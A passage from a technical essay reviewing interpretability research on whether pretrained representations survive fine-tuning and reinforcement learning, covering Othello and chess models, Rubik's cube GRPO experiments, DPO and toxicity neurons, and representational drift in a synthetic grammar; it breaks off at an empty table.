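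Training also stops long before the limit described in the argument. If developers fine-tuned a large language model to control a robot, they would probably stop well before it lost its knowledge of medieval history. But if they trained a small model from scratch to copy the robot's movements, nothing in its training would teach it history. A safety tool that reads some piece of knowledge from the large model might not find that knowledge in the small one.

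Many reinforcement learning set-ups also penalise the model for moving away from its original output probabilities. This changes the limit itself. If β is the strength of the penalty and r is the reward, the best achievable policy is

π(a | s) ∝ π_base(a | s) · exp(r(s, a) / β).

Suppose the base model gives each of the ten legal moves in a position a probability of 0.1. Two of the moves win and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the best policy gives each winning move a probability of 0.20 and each losing move 0.07, so the model still has to identify all ten legal moves. With β = 0.01, the winning moves get 0.5 each and the losing moves get almost nothing. With no penalty, always choosing the same winning move is as good as splitting the probability between the two. A strong penalty therefore preserves much of what the base model needed to know, while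 a weak one preserves little beyond the choice between equally good moves.

Developers could also protect the board deliberately. They could freeze the layers that compute it and train new layers on top to play well. This would guarantee that the board stays in the activations, but the new layers might learn a shortcut that doesn't use it, leaving it an unread feature. Developers could instead keep training the model to predict the board as well as to win, so that discarding the board directly raises the training loss.

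### Championship games are not a fine-tuning test

Li and colleagues trained one copy of Othello-GPT on championship games and another on random legal games. The championship copy represented the board much less accurately, which seems at first to support the value-equivalence argument.

The championship model never had an accurate board to discard. Both models started from random weights and trained separately. The championship model learned to predict the moves of people who were trying to win, but it received no reward for winning. Its top prediction was illegal about 5% of the time.

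The amount of data is probably a large part of the explanation, since there were about 140,000 championship games compared with 20 million random ones. Strong players also avoid many legal moves, so their games cover a narrower range of positions.

A third model, trained on 140,000 random games, would separate the effect of the data's size from that of its content. To study retention, researchers could instead continue training the random-game model on championship games and probe it on the same positions before and after. The model would still be learning by imitation, however, so testing the argument itself would require a reward for winning.

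### Learning to solve a Rubik's cube

*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* comes closer to such a test, because its models learned to track a hidden state and were then trained for reward. The experiments used two Rubik's cubes, a 2×2×2 with 24 coloured squares and a 3×3×3 with 54. The input gives the colours of a scrambled cube, followed by the moves of a shortest solution. It never shows the cube after each move, so the model has to work out the later states itself.

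The researchers compared three ways of training a model before reinforcement learning:

- Moves only. The model learns to predict the next move of a shortest solution.
- State pretraining. The model first learns to predict the colour of every square after each of a series of random moves, then trains on solutions.
- Joint training. The model learns to predict moves and colours at the same time, on the same solutions.

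They then applied group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at a problem and reinforces the better ones. They sampled eight attempts at each cube and gave each attempt a reward of 1 if it solved the cube and 0 otherwise. The penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak (β = 0.01).

Before GRPO, linear probes decoded the cube's state more accurately from models that had trained on colours, by either method, than from models that had not. The state-pretrained models still had this advantage after a full round of training on solutions, which didn't reward them for predicting colours. However, this compares different models rather than one model before and after that round, so it doesn't show how much of the representation the state-pretrained models lost.

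In a related experiment, the researchers varied only the amount of state pretraining. On the small cube, probe accuracy was 0.39 with no state pretraining and 0.75 after five passes over an eighth of the available data. Guessing among six colours would give about 0.17.

They also used the probes to steer the models. At several layers, they replaced the directions for the current cube's colours with those for a different cube that shared no good next move with the first. The models that had trained on colours chose a good move for the new cube more often, which suggests that they relied more on the representation.

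The table shows the share of 3×3×3 cubes that each model solved with at most three moves more than necessary:

| | Half of the solutions | All of the solutions | Half, then GRPO on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| State pretraining | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| Joint training | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

GRPO added 2.2 percentage points to the moves-only model, 4.4 to the state-pretrained one and 3.9 to the jointly trained one. In all three cases it helped more than further supervised training on the same cubes.

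On the small cube, the benefit of GRPO clearly depended on the state representation. Across 41 models with different amounts of pretraining, the correlation between probe accuracy and the gain from GRPO was 0.80. Models with the least accurate probes gained only 0.6 points on average, because many of them almost never solved a cube, so GRPO had no successful attempts to reinforce.

The evidence from the large cube is weaker. The correlation there was 0.35, and it rose to 0.84 only when the researchers left out the models with the lowest probe accuracy. Those models had gained 5.6 points, a larger gain than three of the other five groups made. The researchers attribute this to these models having more room to improve. That is plausible, but it means GRPO could produce sizeable gains even where the representation was relatively poor.

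The study reports no probes run after GRPO, so it doesn't show whether training for reward improved the cube representation, left it unchanged or damaged it. On the large cube, probe accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the final solving rate. But its correlation with the solving rate before GRPO was 0.96, so the 0.98 could just reflect differences in skill that GRPO left in place.

### What chess models bring to reinforcement learning

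In chess, too, the results of reinforcement learning depend heavily on what a model learned earlier. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They then fine-tuned the models on puzzles with written-out lines of possible play, and then trained them with GRPO, rewarding them only when they got every move of a solution right.

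Models that were better at predicting human games before GRPO solved more puzzles after it. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and final score strengthened slightly with more reinforcement learning compute, from −0.93 at the lowest level analysed to −0.99 at the highest. We might expect it to weaken if reinforcement learning were replacing what the models learned from human games. However, most of the runs covered only the early part of the learning curve, so they provide little evidence about what much longer training would do.

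GRPO also changed which moves the models preferred. On easy puzzles, it mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. A promoted move could reflect knowledge that the model already had but rarely used, or something it had just learned, and Shen and colleagues did not report board probes that would help to distinguish the two. They also calculated the probabilities over legal moves only, so this part of the analysis would not have detected an increase in illegal moves, which would be a natural sign of a damaged board representation.

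Models that start with little knowledge of chess gain much less. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to three general-purpose language models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Two learned nothing useful from a reward for finding the exact best move. A graded reward based on a strong chess network's estimate of each move worked better, but puzzle accuracy still levelled off at 25% to 30%. Chess models rated at 1800 Elo, a strong club player's level, solve about 66%.

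To find out why, Hwang and colleagues gave the original models a position and one to five legal moves, and asked for the resulting position. Every model scored 0.0%. They conclude that the models lacked a basic understanding of chess and that reinforcement learning alone may not be able to supply it.

That score is less informative than it looks because an answer counted only if the whole position was right. A model that got each square right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 64 right on about 0.1% of boards. A model that copied the starting position would have nearly every square right after one move but still score zero. The test also relied on written answers rather than probes.

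The models had little need to learn to track a board during reinforcement learning, because each prompt contained the current position and a list of the legal moves. A model could choose a legal move without working out either. The plateau shows that the reward did not make these models strong chess players, but it leaves open whether a reward that depended on tracking the board would have built a better representation of it.

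*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* describes a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that started out poor at chess but surpassed leading open-source reasoning models after supervised fine-tuning on chess data followed by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning also reduced the model's hallucinations, although it was not meant to. If the model had been losing its representation of the board, we would expect it to make more false statements about chess.

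A model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to its representation of the board. When the supervised stage had taught the model only to name the best move, reinforcement learning led it to write reasoning inconsistent with the move it chose. Training on sequences of several moves avoided the problem and produced similar playing strength. A model could therefore describe the board wrongly while using an accurate representation of it, or the reverse.

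### Testing the argument on an irrelevant part of the board

The value-equivalence argument shows that a reward for winning can't guarantee that a board representation survives unlimited training. It doesn't cover how quickly the representation would decay, so it doesn't predict a loss over the lengths of training that developers use. Chess and the full Rubik's cube are also poor tests for such a loss, because almost every detail of the position can affect the reward. Both sides of the dispute would expect a good player to keep representing most of those details.

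A more revealing experiment would make part of the state irrelevant. We could take a model that tracks all six colours of a 3×3×3 cube and reward it for making one face entirely white. This task requires tracking the white squares but not distinguishing red from green. We could train one probe to distinguish white from other colours and another to distinguish red from green, and apply both throughout fine-tuning. Because the input includes the scrambled cube's colours, we should probe the state only after several moves, when the model can no longer copy the answer from the input.

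If training for reward discards information that doesn't affect the reward, the red-green probe should fail while the white probe stays accurate. A second copy, trained for the same time to solve the whole cube, would show how much of any decline comes from reinforcement learning in general. At least one run should have no penalty for moving away from the starting model, since that penalty could preserve the distinction between red and green. Training should also continue well after the solving rate levels off. If the distinction disappeared only then, the result would support the argument about the limit but would matter little for models whose developers stop training earlier.

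## Does fine-tuning only add a thin layer over what was learned?

Othello research still lacks a before-and-after comparison of fine-tuning, but one exists for simpler skills, such as counting letters. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters the capabilities a model learned in pretraining. In their account, it usually adds a small change on top, or "wrapper," that makes the old capability look as if it has gone.

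They split each input into an instruction, which identifies the capability to use, and the data to use it on. A model has a capability if a linear probe at some layer can read the right answer for every input with that instruction. A capability can therefore survive under this definition even if the model's output is always wrong. If f is the old capability and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes

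new output = g(f(x)).

For example, f might count the a's in a string and g might add 1 to that count. An old capability is strongly relevant to a new task if some g gives the right answer throughout the task. It is weakly relevant if g works only on the fine-tuning examples, because of an accidental pattern in them.

### Counting a's, then b's

Jain and colleagues studied two kinds of model. They built the first with Tracr, which compiles a short program directly into a transformer's weights, so they knew exactly how the model counted a's. The second, a six-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters, learned to count from examples. Its training strings came from a formal grammar, a set of rules that expand symbols into other symbols until only letters remain. Tokens at the start of each string specified a task and a letter, such as counting the a's in the last 40 positions.

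They then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps to count b's, and planted a shortcut in some of the data. The grammar model's shortcut strings always had exactly one more b than a, so the model could count the a's and add one. They also varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, and how often counting b's had appeared in pretraining. The more often it had appeared, the more relevant the old capability was to the new task.

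The shortcut worked as intended. After fine-tuning only on shortcut strings, one model that had little earlier training on b's scored 100% on new shortcut strings and 0% on others. The table shows how well the grammar models could still count a's in strings without the shortcut. All of them had scored about 100% before fine-tuning.

| Share of b's in pretraining counts | Learning rate | Fine-tuned without the shortcut | Fine-tuned only on the shortcut |
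|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00001 | 10.2% | 17.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 29.0% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 0.00001 | 97.5% | 41.2% |
| 30% | 0.000001 | 99.9% | 97.6% |

Judged by behaviour alone, the models with little practice at b's had largely lost the ability to count a's.

### Signs that the old skill remained

To look for a wrapper, Jain and colleagues estimated which neurons most increased the error on the old task and set a few of them to zero. In models that had little practice counting b's and were fine-tuned at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the counting of a's and made the counting of b's worse. In the compiled model, removing a single weight raised accuracy on the old task by over 60%. It still gave a range of answers afterwards, so the gain did not come from repeating one common number.

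This is their best evidence for a wrapper. They used the old task to choose the neurons, but deleting a few neurons can hardly teach a network to count. But in the compiled model, the effect appeared only after fine-tuning on data with the shortcut.

They also trained a linear probe on the output of each layer. In most settings, the probes could recover the number of a's about as well as in the base model, so the count was still present even though the fine-tuned model did not use it.

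Finally, they retrained the fine-tuned models to count a's, using a lower learning rate than in fine-tuning. They call this reverse fine-tuning, and say a capability has been revived if it returns quickly. Their baseline was a model that had first learned to count b's and was then trained to count a's, which is a fairer comparison than a random network.

| Model | Steps to count a's again | Saving over the baseline |
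|---|---|---|
| Old capability strongly relevant | 100–1,000 | 78–98% |
| Old capability weakly relevant | 3,000 | 33% |
| Baseline | 4,500 | – |

The saving in training was smallest for the weakly relevant capability, even though the pruning evidence was clearest there. The true saving may be larger than 33%, because the baseline reached perfect accuracy only at a higher learning rate. Even so, three thousand steps is a lot of training if it only has to undo a change in a few neurons.

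Jain and colleagues also tried to remove a skill directly, by training some models to give the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. Probes could still generally recover the number of a's, and the models regained the skill about as quickly as after ordinary fine-tuning.

In another experiment, an unusual prompt brought the skill back without retraining. During pretraining, three tokens all meant "count", but two of them appeared only in questions about a's. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count b's using the third token. Afterwards, the model failed to count a's when prompted with the third token but counted them perfectly with either of the other two, provided that counting b's had been common enough in pretraining.

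### Stories without twists

Jain and colleagues repeated some of these tests on 91-million-parameter models that wrote children's stories to order. An instruction could ask for a feature such as a twist. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists in three ways. The simplest was to remove all stories with twists from the data. The second also replaced the instruction "foreshadowing" with "twist", and the third added the instruction "twist" to stories that had none. They then retrained the models on stories with twists, alongside a control that had never seen one. A classifier estimated the share of generated stories with a twist:

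| Fine-tuning, at the higher learning rate | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories with twists removed | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Also "foreshadowing" replaced by "twist" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Also "twist" added to stories without one | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Control that never saw a twist | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Only the third method brought the share down to the control's level, so only that row is a clean test of revival. It shows a clear head start at 30 and 300 steps, but the figures are noisy. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories, so a single story would change a figure by six points. The models' prediction error on stories with twists is stronger evidence, because it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

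Probes also detected twists almost as accurately after fine-tuning as before. But the probes were run on finished stories, so they show only that the model could still recognise a twist, which is easier than inventing one.

### A changed readout, and what happens at higher learning rates

The clearest example of a changed readout is a second compiled model, which found the fifth-largest letter in a list. Its first layer sorted the letters, and its third layer, the last, read off the fifth. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the model to find a letter of a different rank. The easiest way to do this is to keep the sorting and change only which position is read.

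At the lowest learning rate, fine-tuning did that, and the model was 91% accurate on the new task. At the next two rates, it also distorted the sorting, and accuracy was only 29% and 53%. At the highest rate, the sorting was also distorted, but accuracy reached 99%, presumably because the model had found another way to do the task.

The compiled letter-counter shows why behaviour alone can't reveal whether fine-tuning removed a skill or only gated it. After fine-tuning without the shortcut, it counted b's with 98.8% accuracy at a learning rate of 0.01 and 100% at a rate of 0.1. Its accuracy at counting a's was 0% both times. But the model fine-tuned at 0.01 still attended to the a's, and retraining at a rate one hundred times lower restored its ability to count them. The same retraining did not restore that ability in the model fine-tuned at 0.1.

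The grammar models showed a milder version of this. Their probes lost accuracy at the higher of the two learning rates in the table above when the old capability was weakly relevant. The finding that fine-tuning rarely alters capabilities therefore depends on the learning rate. Jain and colleagues limited their claim to fine-tuning at rates well below those of pretraining, often 10 to 1,000 times lower.

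### A small shift away from the old feature

A model can also stop using a feature without gaining a new component in its last layers. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how preference tuning made GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer language model, less toxic. They trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO) on about 24,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which lowered its average toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208.

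Each neuron in an MLP has two vectors. The key k determines how strongly the neuron responds to the residual stream x, and the value v is what it then adds to the stream:

contribution = GELU(x·k) · v

GELU is a function that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into negative numbers close to zero. Lee and colleagues trained a probe for toxicity and found neurons whose value vectors pointed in the same direction as the probe. When active, these neurons made insults and swear words more likely.

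DPO barely changed those neurons. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. According to Lee and colleagues, the toxicity fell in three steps:

1. DPO slightly changed the values of many neurons in earlier layers, most of which were inactive on these prompts and so had small negative activations.
2. Together, these tiny changes shifted the residual stream by a consistent amount δ.
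3. The shifted stream matched the toxic neurons' keys less well, so these neurons responded less.

Suppose that x·k is 0.5 before DPO, which gives an activation of 0.35. If the shift lowers x·k to 0.1, the activation drops to 0.05. The neuron could still promote the same words, but it now rarely gets the input required to activate it strongly, so its contribution is close to dormant.

Lee and colleagues tried to undo the training by multiplying the keys of just seven toxic neurons by 10. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its original level. They say this happens because larger keys enlarge the region of activation space in which the neurons fire. But by their own definition, which leaves out bias terms, that region contains every x for which x·k is positive, and multiplying k by 10 doesn't change the sign. It makes the neurons respond more strongly wherever they were already active. In the example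 above, the activation would rise from 0.05 to 0.84, well above its original 0.35. The experiment shows that the neurons can still produce toxic text, but not that the shift alone had suppressed them. Applying the same scaling to the original GPT-2 would help show how much toxicity the scaling itself adds.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Andrew Lee, the earlier study's first author, tested the explanation directly in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They took the original model and set the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If lower activations in these neurons explained the drop in toxicity, this should have reproduced most of it. It reproduced 24% of the drop in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

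The rest came from small changes throughout the network. Slightly more than half of all neurons moved the stream away from the toxic direction and the others moved it closer, so the improvement was the difference between two large, opposing effects. Yang and colleagues sorted the helpful neurons into four groups and found that patching all four roughly matched or exceeded the effect of DPO. But together these groups contain every neuron that helped, so the result doesn't narrow down where the change happened.

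Yang and colleagues thus reject the idea that DPO works mainly through a few toxic neurons, but they keep the broader conclusion that the harmful capability is "merely thinly masked". They infer this from how small and widespread the changes are. The wrapper account needs a similar revision, since it places the change in a few components in the later half of the model. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO spreads its changes out because, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, it penalises the model for moving away from its original outputs, but they did not test this. In the mixed Othello models, the path that chose between similar rules was in the middle layers, so those models can also switch behaviour without a late wrapper.

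### Stronger use of an existing circuit

Fine-tuning can also improve a skill by making more use of mechanisms that the base model already has. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave models descriptions of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F", and asked what one of the boxes contained. The base model, Llama-7B, was right 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82% of the time, although their fine-tuning didn't include the box task.

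Prakash and colleagues traced the skill in Llama-7B to 72 attention heads, which work in four steps:

1. Some heads collect information about each box's part of the text.
2. Others use it to work out the position of the right object in the list.
3. A third group carries this position to the end of the prompt.
4. The last group looks up the object at that position and outputs it.

They then switched off all other attention heads, by fixing them at their average outputs, and tested the same 72 heads in each model.

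| Model | Whole model | Only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned on conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B, fine-tuned on arithmetic with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B, fine-tuned on arithmetic without LoRA | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored almost zero, so the old circuit had clearly survived. Prakash and colleagues emphasise that it retained at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's accuracy, but most of that accuracy was there before fine-tuning. The old heads alone account for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points that arithmetic training added. When the researchers searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads, including nearly all the original ones. The extra heads did the same jobs as the old ones.

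They also copied the outputs of individual groups of heads from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B. Copying the last group's output raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. This shows that the base model could still use the fine-tuned activations, so fine-tuning had hardly changed the encoding. The result is weaker evidence that the improvement happened in that group, because the group's output also reflects any improvement in the earlier steps.

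*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found that, in circuits for mathematical tasks, fine-tuning changed the connections between components two to three times as much as the components themselves. The old components may therefore survive while fine-tuning changes how they are connected. Arithmetic training did not penalize Llama-7B for tracking boxes, so the survival of that circuit is only weak evidence that a skill would survive fine-tuning that does penalize it.

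### Why quick revival does not prove a wrapper

An old skill could return quickly because fine-tuning only added a wrapper over it, or because fine-tuning destroyed only part of it. Suppose a model works out the Othello board with 100 local rules, each of which takes 100 training steps to learn. If fine-tuning destroys ten of the rules, a probe will find errors in the model's board. Relearning those ten takes 1,000 steps, 90% fewer than the 10,000 a new model would need, even though fine-tuning removed them completely.

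Full-size models can also be repaired quickly after real damage. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) found that at least one benchmark score collapsed in 13 of 14 fine-tuning runs. The paper describes a way to recover damaged skills without retraining, by comparing the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. The repair takes little compute because it starts from a copy of the original weights.

Slow relearning doesn't prove removal either. Luo and colleagues deleted rules from a synthetic grammar and found that fine-tuned networks relearned the lowest-level rules more slowly than new networks learned them, because the fine-tuned networks first had to undo the suppression. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, discussed below, Sheikh (2026) found fast recovery after a failure that had looked like lost competence. *DETER* (2026) reports that models trained to suppress medical knowledge during pretraining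 needed more fine-tuning to learn medicine than models whose training data had left it out.

Retraining a model on data that don't contain the skill is one way to rule out relearning. Sheikh trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 579 of its own solutions to mathematics problems, about eight times each, after which it solved 95.4% of test problems. Twenty updates of harsh training on unrelated instructions then cut this to 59.3%, but did not harm a model that had been trained on more solutions, once each.

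Sheikh first added the word "Wait" whenever the damaged model stopped too early. This recovered only 41% of the loss, which counted as evidence of lost competence under a criterion fixed in advance. But five updates on new mathematics solutions closed 98% of the gap to the undamaged model. To check whether these updates were reteaching mathematics, Sheikh trained the damaged model on answers to ordinary chat prompts, which showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics. Twenty of these updates also closed 98% of the gap.

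The skill must therefore have survived. However, Sheikh used LoRA, which leaves the base weights unchanged, so recovery was always possible in principle. The result also doesn't show whether the suppression came from a wrapper in the later layers, a shift spread across the network, or something else.

Evidence for a wrapper in particular has to come from the model before retraining, or from limits on what retraining can change. Three tests would help:

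- Probe the layers below the supposed wrapper. The old feature should be as accurate there as in a copy of the base model, including on inputs where the old and new tasks have different answers.
- Stitch the base model's upper layers onto the fine-tuned lower ones, which should restore the old skill at once only if the lower layers are undamaged.
- Retrain on only part of the old task. A model that counted a's could practise on strings with fewer than ten of them, then face strings with more. If retraining only removes a wrapper, the skill should return for both. If it repairs damage piece by piece, the untrained part should lag behind, much as practice with knight checks failed to help chess models with blocks.

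Jain and colleagues' pruning and probing results meet much of this standard for letter-counting models fine-tuned with the shortcut and a low learning rate. For the story-writing models, the evidence comes only from probes and retraining. Those results are good evidence that the knowledge of twists survived, but they don't show whether a wrapper was hiding it.

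## How long do the old representations last as fine-tuning continues?

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned their letter-counting models for 10,000 steps. A representation that survives 10,000 steps might not survive ten million, so one check isn't enough to tell whether fine-tuning leaves it intact or just hasn't degraded it yet. Luo and colleagues followed small transformers for up to ten million fine-tuning steps. The old behaviour disappeared early, while the representations behind it lasted orders of magnitude longer before they decayed too.

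The models had learned an artificial grammar, and fine-tuning took away half of its rules and added none. This is the closest controlled experiment to restricting the legal moves in a board game.

### A grammar with hidden symbols

The grammar belongs to a family called the Random Hierarchy Model, which Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced to study how networks learn layered structure. As in the letter-counting grammar, symbols expand until only letters remain. Here each symbol expands into a pair from the level below. Every symbol has several possible expansions, and no pair can come from two different symbols. A small grammar of this kind, with two levels, could look like this:

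| Symbol | Rule that fine-tuning keeps | Rule that fine-tuning deletes |
|---|---|---|
| P | AB | BC |
| Q | CA | BA |
| A | ef | hg |
| B | fh | eg |
| C | ge | hf |

To write a sequence, we might start from P, choose AB, then expand A as hg and B as fh, which gives hgfh. P can produce eight sequences in all. Without the rules in the last column, it can produce only effh.

A network trained on these sequences receives the letters but never A, B or C. It can still infer them, because ef and hg appear in the same contexts. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024) explains more precisely that letter groups with the same correlations to the rest of the sequence probably share a hidden symbol, so a learner can group them. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks learn to represent such equivalent groups in nearly the same way. The hidden symbols therefore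 have the same role here as the board does in Othello.

The grammars in the fine-tuning study had 24 symbols per level and four levels, so each sequence was 16 letters long. Each symbol had m rules (6, 8 or 10), and fine-tuning kept half of them (m_keep). Reducing six rules per symbol to three cuts the number of sequences one top symbol can produce from 6^15 (about 470 billion) to 3^15 (about 14 million), which is 0.003% of the original number.

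### Three ways to look for a deleted rule

Luo and colleagues took three kinds of measurement throughout fine-tuning:

- Generation. The network writes 8,192 sequences, and a parser works out which rules it used. The share of deleted rules starts at 1/2 at every level.
- Representation. The researchers take a sequence and replace a kept expansion with a deleted one of the same symbol, such as ef with hg. An overlap score, q, compares the network's activations for the two versions. It is close to 1 if the network treats them as equivalent. Replacing the symbol itself, for example A with B, shows how low q goes when the meaning changes.
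- Prediction. The network predicts the last letter of a sequence. In the most informative test, the context contains deleted rules but the ending follows the kept ones. In the small grammar, we could show the network hg and score its prediction of fh. The fine-tuning data never contain hg, but a network that recognises it as an A knows that B comes next.

They also trained linear probes to identify the hidden symbol, using only kept rules, and tested them on deleted ones. A probe trained on hg labelled as A could have learned the label. Without that training, a probe can identify hg as A only if the network represents hg in the same way as ef. If it fails, the network no longer groups the two pairs, though some trace of the old grouping may remain.

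The deleted rules disappeared from the network's output first. By then, q and the probes' accuracy had hardly changed, and the network could still use contexts that contained deleted rules. All three got worse only much later.

For a long stretch of training, then, the network could still use the deleted rules to interpret its input, even though it no longer produced text that followed them. In the terms used for the toy network, its knowledge of these rules was dormant on the fine-tuning data. The data did not require that knowledge, but an input such as hg activated it immediately.

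However, such an input did not revive the old behaviour. Luo and colleagues gave the network the first half of a sequence that included deleted rules and had it generate the second half. It used almost entirely kept rules, and its half usually fitted the first. Much later in fine-tuning, the halves often no longer fitted together, but only when the first half contained deleted rules, which the network could by then no longer process.

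### Why suppression is fast

In the simplified model described earlier, the first step of fine-tuning depends on the difference between the new and old probabilities. For neighbouring letters, this difference is large. If a letter has six equally likely successors and fine-tuning keeps three, the probability of each kept successor rises from 1/6 to 1/3 and that of each deleted one falls from 1/6 to 0.

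Higher-level rules connect letters that are further apart. With m rules per symbol, about m^ℓ different routes through the rules lead from the context to the next letter at level ℓ, where level 1 is the bottom. Averaging over so many routes brings the probabilities close to uniform, so deleting rules changes them less. Luo and colleagues estimate the typical change as

δ_ℓ ≈ √[(1/v) · (1/m_keep^ℓ − 1/m^ℓ)],

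where v is the number of symbols per level. If m_keep is much smaller than m, the second fraction hardly matters, and δ_ℓ shrinks in proportion to m_keep^(−ℓ/2). If the time to suppress a rule is inversely proportional to this signal, then

suppression time ∝ m_keep^(ℓ/2).

For m_keep = 3, the relative times for levels 1 to 4 are about 1.7, 3, 5.2 and 9, so the deleted rules at the top should last about five times as long as those at the bottom. The experiments fit this formula, since the levels began to change at different steps but their curves lined up when the researchers divided the step count by m_keep^(ℓ/2). The curves also lined up in a three-level grammar where fine-tuning kept two, four or six of eight rules.

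The number of examples needed rises much more steeply from level to level in pretraining than in suppression. Luo and colleagues use an estimate that, with six rules per symbol, a network needs 6^4, or about 1,300, times as many examples to learn the top level as the bottom one. They think suppression is much more even across levels because the network already has the hidden symbols and doesn't need to reconstruct them.

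Although the formula fits well, its derivation holds only for level 1. The derivation assumes that a linear readout from fixed features makes the predictions and that the first push persists until the output changes, and neither assumption holds at higher levels. To test them, Luo and colleagues trained a linearised copy of the network, in which the outputs depend on the weight changes only to first order. The copy suppressed the bottom rules on schedule but the higher ones more slowly than the real network did. Changes in the features must therefore help with suppression at higher levels. Luo and colleagues describe the formula's success at those levels as an open problem.

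The approximation is also loose for these experiments because it assumes that fine-tuning keeps a small fraction of the rules, and here it usually kept half. With m = 6 and m_keep = 3, the full expression for δ_ℓ gives relative times of 1, 1.4, 2.3 and 3.8, while the simple formula gives 1, 1.7, 3 and 5.2. The simple formula is therefore better supported by observation than by the theory.

### Why the representations last longer

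Fine-tuning on fewer rules, like fine-tuning with a reward for winning, doesn't directly destroy the representations that the new task doesn't need. Luo and colleagues propose that these representations decay through noise. Each training step uses a small random batch of examples, which pushes the weights slightly off course, and these errors accumulate.

This idea makes a testable prediction about the learning rate, η. The training algorithm Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, so each step has a size of about η whether the gradient is strong or weak. If all the steps go in the same direction, then after t steps the weight has moved by about

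ηt.

If their directions are random, most of the movement cancels out, and the typical distance is only

η√t.

Moving a distance D therefore takes about D/η steps under a steady push and about (D/η)² steps under noise. With D = 0.01 and η = 0.0001, that is 100 steps under a steady push and 10,000 under noise. Tripling the learning rate η cuts these to about 33 and 1,111 steps, or a third and a ninth as many.

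Luo and colleagues fine-tuned at learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. The curves for the generation of deleted rules coincided when plotted against the learning rate times the number of training steps (ηt). The curves for q and for probe accuracy coincided when plotted against η²t. Later in training, the network's total distance from its pretrained weights also followed η²t and grew roughly as √t, as in a random walk.

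In a second test, the researchers checked whether the network was losing the representations because training kept making the deleted rules less likely. They changed the loss to ignore any wrong token whose score was more than 8 below the highest, the point at which it is about 3,000 times less likely than the top token. The network's rate of generating deleted rules then levelled off at a small value instead of continuing to fall. The representations still decayed on the same schedule, so continued suppression was not the cause.

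*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) studies representational drift, neuroscientists' term for slow change in neural activity while performance stays stable. It analyses a simple linear network that kept training after it had learned its task. Many settings of the network's weights worked equally well. Training corrected any movement that hurt performance but not movement among these settings, so the weights drifted among them.

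In their model, the representations of frequent inputs drifted more slowly. A deleted rule is at the other extreme because it never appears. Training keeps the representations of the remaining rules consistent with one another, but it does nothing to keep hg aligned with ef.

The square law depends on the kind of noise and the training algorithm. In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network, which used plain gradient descent, the rate of drift was proportional to η³, where η is the learning rate, so tripling η would make drift 27 times faster. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, explains when each law applies. If noise pushes the weights directly from one good solution to another, the rate grows with η². If that push vanishes at the solutions, the weights must first stray from them, which adds another factor of η.

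A separate theory supports the two timescales for Adam. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, show that Adam reaches a region of low loss in about 1/η steps and then moves along that region over about 1/η² steps. In their analysis, the later movement tends towards solutions where small changes to the weights affect the loss less, so late changes in a network may not be purely random.

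### Weight decay and a pull towards the old weights

Weight decay can also wear the old representations away. At each step it multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ), where λ sets its strength. The gradient maintains the weights that the new data need. Other weights shrink towards zero over about

1/(ηλ) steps.

Luo and colleagues found that the representations disappeared on the timescale of weight decay when that was shorter than the time noise needed to remove them. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as a typical weight-decay coefficient (λ) for training language models. With that value and a learning rate of 0.0001, decay takes about 100,000 steps.

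| What happens | Cause | Steps needed | Effect of a tenfold lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
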